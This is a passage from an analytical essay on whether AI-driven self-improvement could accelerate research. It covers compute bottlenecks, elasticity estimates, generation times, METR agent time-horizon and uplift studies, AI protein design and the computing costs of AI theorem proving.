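AI changes this because better software also supplies more research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, $C$. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R = CA$ and

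$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate. It rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for a rising rate as $r = \lambda/\beta > 1$, where $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. When $r$ is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to produce the next doubling of research.

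The acceleration can be slow even when this condition is met. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, so $r$ is 1.5. Each doubling then takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. The fifth takes about seven months, and efficiency would become infinite only after almost eight years. If $\beta$ were 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the one before.

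Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. But the estimates are rough. The range for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and a study of computer chess put $r$ at 0.83.

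These figures assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the earlier period, when people still do much of it. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes models 0.8 percent more capable, and that every 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.5 percent. The loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how easily researchers find new ones, which might add another 0.5. The total of 0.9 is below 1, so progress would slow without more people or hardware.

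Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI companies are to the threshold at which progress sustains its own acceleration. Companies would reach it if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

Even if progress passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others. If two parts use equal amounts of compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. AI might also become extremely good at tuning algorithms, where a computer can score the results, without improving as quickly at other work. A software intelligence explosion might then do little for biology at first.

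### The compute-bottleneck objection

Many people who doubt that a software intelligence explosion is possible think the need to run experiments would hold it back. They argue that nobody can tell which training methods work just by thinking, so beyond some point extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. New ideas would also take more and more experiments to find, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down. Kelly makes the same argument about experiments on cells.

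Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, examines the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025). A precise version of the objection uses the same elasticity formula that economists apply to thinking and physical work, with AI researchers as one input and compute as the other. Epoch AI used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that caps AI progress at five or six times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company has and however clever they are. According to Davidson, other economic estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives caps of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

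Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' ability matters a great deal.

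Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, as firms find better ways of working. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work within days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of the case, because they may need experiments to find out which ways of working are better. Davidson adds that there are several ways to improve an AI system, such as writing better tools for an existing model, and only one of them has to succeed with little compute.

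The main dispute is about how many experiments a company can run with its compute. Researchers need compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The numbers of AI researchers and experiments then grow together, so neither stays fixed and limits the other.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and these need more compute as models grow. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a tight bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it has not. But AI companies also hired many more researchers during those years, which could have hidden part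 of the bottleneck's effect.

A commenter on Davidson's post argues from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while human effort in leading AI research has grown at most about 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have far more compute than their staff could use and would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but they keep buying more. Davidson finds this convincing against the simple version of the objection, but not against the version about near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

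Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the cap is at least 32 times today's pace, and compute would do little to limit progress until late in the process. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could, in less than a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

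Manufacturing figures are a poor way to settle this, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies react to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The better compute can stand in for people, the more the company will switch. If $K$ is research compute, $H$ is staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute, then

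$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

so the elasticity $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this measure, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

They then replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for the company's frontier training. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

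An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 300 times as much of it per researcher. That gives an elasticity of about 2.5. But if the company's largest model also takes 300 times as much compute to train, a near-frontier experiment costs 30 times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number of them per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with extra staff despite their higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

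It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The first version has better data behind it, but its result also changed when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. The elasticity dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements. In the equal-weight formula, that would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast. The second version gave results close to zero or below it in every such check.

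Whitfill and Wu's figures for research compute are especially weak. A news report had put OpenAI's spending on research compute at one third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second version depends on how companies adjust that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a conflicting estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. The wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

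Much depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number $x$. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as one at full size, $x$ is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A large but fixed $x$ gives only a one-time gain. To keep compute from becoming a bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep raising $x$ by learning more from ever smaller experiments. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues find the evidence on experiments mixed and call for more data.

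AI companies could collect that data fairly easily. They could have researchers rank a few dozen new training methods using models a thousandth of full size, then try all of them at full size and see how often the rankings agree. Repeating the test with better AI researchers would show whether $x$ rises.

### More capable researchers or more of them

Whitfill and Wu also treat researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

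The model divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share $\alpha$, which Tadepalli calls capability. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better or with less compute raises efficiency, and only learning to do a new task raises capability. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the main calculation.

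Let $L$ be the amount of human labour, and let $X$ be the amount of AI labour that the fixed hardware can supply, counted in human researchers. Research output can never be greater than either of these:

$$L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The first is the total workforce, which grows as AI becomes more efficient. The second is the limit set by the tasks still left to humans, which rises as AI becomes more capable.

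Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half of their tasks. Even unlimited AI labour would then raise output less than sixfold, because the 1,000 people would still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, this limit rises to more than 100,000-fold. But if the company's hardware supplies only as much labour as another 1,000 researchers, output can at most double. If AI learned to do more tasks, it would only spread the same labour more thinly. So an explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to improve quickly together.

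Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and each has to be above 1. The efficiency return, like $r$ in the simpler equation, is the number of times AI labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when that total doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times more efficient at a given task each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

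Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses task length as a substitute. According to the evaluation organization METR, the length of the tasks that AI models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Records of how long people take to do such tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more training compute. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

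Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Return | Main estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Both | | | 49 percent |

A software intelligence explosion happened in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The main estimate of returns to capability looks high, since the median in the simulations was only 2.01. Even so, returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80 percent of simulations, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

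The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one happened in 85 percent of simulations in the fastest fifth. Three of the four published estimates of the rate that Tadepalli combines are close together, at 0.92 to 1.17 per year on the logarithmic scale.

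The fourth estimate is only 0.09. Researchers retrained older kinds of model with and without various improvements, and accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This was a 2,700-fold gain from improvements that help more in larger models, multiplied by a gain of only 2.6-fold that did not depend on size. At the 2.6-fold rate, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This is a serious problem for the optimistic estimates. If software improved mainly by making better use of ever larger training runs, it might improve much more slowly once hardware stopped growing.

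The model also leaves out much of the compute that AI research needs, because it includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not what they use for experiments or for training new models. It therefore cannot settle the dispute between Davidson and the skeptics, and Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting compute for experiments as a research input makes an explosion look less likely. With this rough correction, total inputs have grown at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8.

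Another omission leads the model to underestimate how much AI could speed up research. The model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It would also treat an AI that was much better than any human at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that one task, although better choices could make every experiment more useful.

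### The time each round takes

In all these equations, a small improvement in AI immediately speeds up research. But real AI companies have to design, train and test a new system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines how explosive the growth can become.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over the work of designing faster ones. After the first doubling the AI designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

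$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

After four years there have been infinitely many doublings, and the computers are infinitely fast.

If new ideas got harder to find, that alone would not change this much. Bloom's figures for computer chips suggest that each doubling takes about 15 percent more research effort than the last, which would extend Solomonoff's series from 4 years to about 4.7. A minimum time per round has a far greater effect. If designing, building and installing new chips always takes at least a year, the first round lasts two years and every later round lasts one. Speed then doubles every year, which is only twice the original pace.

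Ord proves a general result about such rounds. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ability grows to infinity in a finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a limited time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the length of a round shrinks towards zero. If round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ times as long as the first, all the rounds together take only about 100 times as long as the first. If the rounds shrink too slowly, infinitely many of them cannot fit into a limited time, however large the improvement in each round.

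No real technology is likely to meet the first condition. The fastest rounds of improvement are those in which an AI system redesigns the software tools around itself, but Ord expects the gains from these rounds to run out quickly unless the model also improves. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model after its main training. More efficient methods can also shorten the training needed to reach a given ability, but nobody knows how much time these two approaches can save.

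A minimum generation time prevents AI ability from reaching infinity in a finite time, but still allows it to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that each round takes three months and that ability, on some scale, starts at 1. In each round, the AI adds the square of its current ability, so a system twice as able makes an improvement four times as large. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in fifteen months. The corresponding continuous equation, $\dot{A} = A^2$ with time measured in rounds, has no delay between improvements, and its solution reaches infinity by the end of the first round.

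Ord thinks a milder path is quite plausible, in which each round multiplies ability by about the same factor. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, become a steady exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit. If every round doubled ability and the rounds shrank from a year to three months, ability would grow 16-fold a year instead of twofold, though it would double only four times as often.

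Early measurements could not reliably distinguish these paths. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Many people who saw only the first three months would suspect that it was heading there. Some measures could also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a machine's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite once it makes none, even if all its tasks are easy.

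The pace claim depends as much on the size of each round's improvement as on the length of a round. If every round takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four a year, one after another. If each round achieved what human researchers now achieve in three months, AI progress would be no faster than today. A year's worth of progress per round would make it four times as fast, and ten years' worth would make it 40 times as fast. The minimum length of a round would support the pace claim only if harder ideas or a shortage of compute also kept each round's improvement small.

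## Controlled tests of what extra thinking achieves

Models of self-improving AI must include an assumption about how much extra thinking helps research when everything else stays the same. Several groups have measured this on a small scale.

### More time for the same model

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Each model tried every problem under 32 token limits, from 500 to 16,000. At 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2 percent of the problems and s1-32B solved 24.8 percent. Further tokens helped less and less, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, then fell.

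The flattening is more certain than the fall, because with only 60 problems, each is worth 1.7 percentage points, and a small drop after the peak could be due to chance. A newer model trained to reason for longer might peak much later.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares a range of open models by plotting their accuracy against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line and then levels off. Along the straight part, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by about the same factor. For example, if ten times the compute raises a score from 30 to 50 percent, reaching 70 percent takes a hundred times the original amount.

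The curves flatten at different points for different tests. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they flatten below $10^{16}$ operations per question, which an Nvidia B200 chip could perform in about two seconds at full speed. On AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flatten only with many more operations. So a ceiling on an easy test is weak evidence of a similar ceiling on harder problems. These points come from different models, so thinking time was not the only thing that varied.

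This evidence supports the diminishing-returns claim when the input is compute and the outcome is a test score. It supports the pace claim less strongly, because compute keeps getting cheaper. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, after about 20 months ten times as much thinking costs no more than the original amount did.

A model can also make several attempts at a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

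$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will solve it at least once in 63 percent of batches of a hundred tries. But someone has to recognize the right answer. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and its wrong attempts all give the same answer. A majority vote among three attempts is right only 35 percent of the time, while a reliable checker would find a right answer among them 78 percent of the time.

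*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information into a coherent outline, shows a similar gap in a more recent model. Combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote raised its average score by 0.5 points at three times the cost, and another way of combining them lowered it by 0.2. Using the answer key to choose the best run added 4.5 points. A higher reasoning effort setting made no clear difference, but it used only 12 percent more tokens, so it barely tested the effect of more thinking.

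In mathematics, Lean can check each attempt, and a company can run thousands of them. In biology, checking usually requires an experiment, so Kelly's problem applies again.

### Skilled workers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an early randomized trial by METR of AI help for skilled workers. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

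The trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. It tested a small number of people, all experts on their own projects, using AI tools from the first half of 2025, so it provides little evidence about later agents.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, although both results were statistically compatible with no effect. Many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably tasks where AI helped most, so the true gains may have been larger. METR called the results "very weak evidence", according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming.

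METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models so that no one had to work without AI. Participants tried to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means giving an already trained model extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

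This is a fairly direct test of better thinking, because the task and the human working time stayed the same. The 1.8-fold gain from one model to another suggests that extra intelligence still helps with such work. But the pilot covered only one task, which a computer can score. It also counted only active human time, so the gain in total elapsed time could differ.

When AI makes individual programmers more productive, their company can gain less than they do. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were getting more done, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes may be partly responsible. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if checking code had become the bottleneck.

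### AI agents against timed professionals

METR also measures what agents can do without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, first complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR takes an average of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is

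$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon completes 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour ones.

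Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

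By early 2026, models were completing most of METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from new, harder tasks. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

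Developers trained the newer models with more compute and data and had larger research staffs, so the trend does not isolate the effect of better thinking. Within software, however, it is strong evidence against the pace claim. Agents now often finish in hours what would take a professional several days, because the tasks involve little physical waiting.

METR's choice of tasks and its estimates of human working time also affect the numbers. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to the 131 that Tadepalli used. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour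 horizon could really be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

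The largest doubt is whether the results apply to work that a computer cannot score. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff rate the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

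*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because between June and October OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to research as a whole.

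### Proteins that a laboratory had to test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a November 2026 test in which the company's models designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins involved in human disease. Thinking alone cannot settle whether such designs work. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

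Success varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 designs that bound to one target, eight to another, and five, three and one to the remaining three. It notes that binding is only an early step. Researchers would still have to test whether a protein is stable, safe and biologically active, long before any clinical trial.

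Estimating how many experiments the AI saved requires knowing how many a laboratory would have needed without it. OpenAI's hit rate equals about nine tests for each protein that binds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a hit rate of 19 percent, or about five tests per success, from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model. The comparison is rough because the two teams worked on partly different problems, but it provides no evidence that the general-purpose model needed fewer tests than the specialized one.

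The larger reduction in testing came earlier, with RFdiffusion. Its developers reported a success rate about a hundred times that of their previous method on the same targets, which implies roughly five tests per success instead of 500. This is strong evidence that better predictions can replace physical tests. However, RFdiffusion learned from a public database of protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining by experiment.

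OpenAI's models did better when they started from a protein that already worked. They redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions, or 70 percent, bound their target. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 66 percent still bound.

Running fewer tests does not always save much time. A laboratory that makes 300 proteins in one batch may wait little longer than one that makes 30, so making fewer mostly saves money and materials. To shorten the wait, an AI has to reduce the number of rounds of testing that must be done one after another.

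An experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 comes closer to testing this. GPT-5 planned mixtures of ingredients for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After three rounds and about two months, the system could make the protein for less than the lowest published production cost. After six rounds, it had tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut that published cost by 40 percent.

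The system needed only six rounds, but it tested around 6,000 mixtures in each. The result therefore depended heavily on the robots, and a comparison with an earlier published cost cannot be used to measure how much GPT-5's choices contributed. GPT-5 halved the number of rounds if human experts or a standard statistical program would have needed 12 with the same equipment, but saved none if they would also have needed six. Researchers could find out by giving GPT-5, the experts and the program the same laboratory and counting the rounds each needs to reach a fixed goal.

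### Testing researchers with less compute

A similar test would be easier to run in AI research, where the scarce input is usually compute. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group innovates. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They have not reported results from either experiment.

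Varying the budget alone would show how much today's researchers depend on compute. An experimenter would have to vary both ability and compute to find out whether better researchers can manage with less compute. In the equal-weight formula from economics, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute. The table shows how many times more progress a team makes with ten times the thinking, first with a full compute budget and then with a tenth of it.

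| Elasticity | Gain with full compute | Gain with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

As compute gets scarcer, the better team's advantage shrinks if thinking and compute are complements and grows if they are substitutes. The experiment could therefore distinguish the two cases without measuring intelligence exactly, as long as the same two kinds of researcher worked under both compute budgets.

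METR already uses a task that could form part of such an experiment. It is based on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in which programmers try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a version with tighter limits, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and later gave the same task to Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2's strong performance was a main reason METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

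This suggests that better models can achieve more even when resources are limited, which is some evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck. But METR would have to compare the same models under a larger budget to learn whether the better model's advantage shrinks or grows. The task also involves training only a small model. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether improvements still work at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

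## What it has cost AI systems to prove theorems

Mathematicians can test an idea without a laboratory, so their field shows how much work a discovery takes when nearly all of that work is thinking. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems, and the developers sometimes published how much computation this took.

### Four days on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million-dollar prize for each. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* reported a proof that a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth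 outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

The work began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28, and they applied it to all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Many agents using the model worked at once, divided into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

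One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that these flows can break down too, even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, took another 17 hours to write a Lean version and verify it.

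Human researchers chose much of the direction. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI does not report how much staff time this took.

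Many of the 10,000 agents joined partway through the 88 hours, so together they worked for less than 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is an average of about 13 million tokens per agent, as much text as a hundred novels.

At 2,000 hours a year, 880,000 hours is 440 years of full-time work, or about five mathematicians working on nothing else for the 92 years since Leray's proof. Mathematicians may well have put in that much effort without settling the question. The comparison is loose, since an agent's hour differs from a mathematician's and many agents probably repeated one another's work. But it suggests that the agents finished so quickly mainly because they worked at the same time, not because they needed much less work.

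OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost 15 million dollars at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost 6.5 million dollars. These estimates are rough because OpenAI has not published what the internal model costs to run. Electricity probably accounted for only about 8,000 dollars, as calculated earlier. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

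The other 170 billion tokens, more than half of the computing, went to other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of those, Euler.

### Ordinary problems and failed attempts

The Euler proof was far cheaper. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours, a total of 5,000 agent-hours. If each produced tokens at the same rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, about 150,000 an hour, together they used about 740 million tokens, which would cost about 37,000 dollars at Astra's public price.

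OpenAI's first well-known result of the year came in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured a limit. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, observes in a passage quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that the model often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches a person might not think worth the time. Most people who had worked on this problem believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. The model kept extending known techniques to try to disprove it, with the persistence that Kelly thinks science needs.

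The best evidence on ordinary problems comes from OpenAI's October release, the source of the 372 results from about 4,000 problems mentioned earlier. An average result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) guess that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The work on Navier–Stokes used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

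This price leaves out the failures. The model made nearly eleven attempts for every success:

$$\frac{4{,}000}{372} \approx 10.8$$

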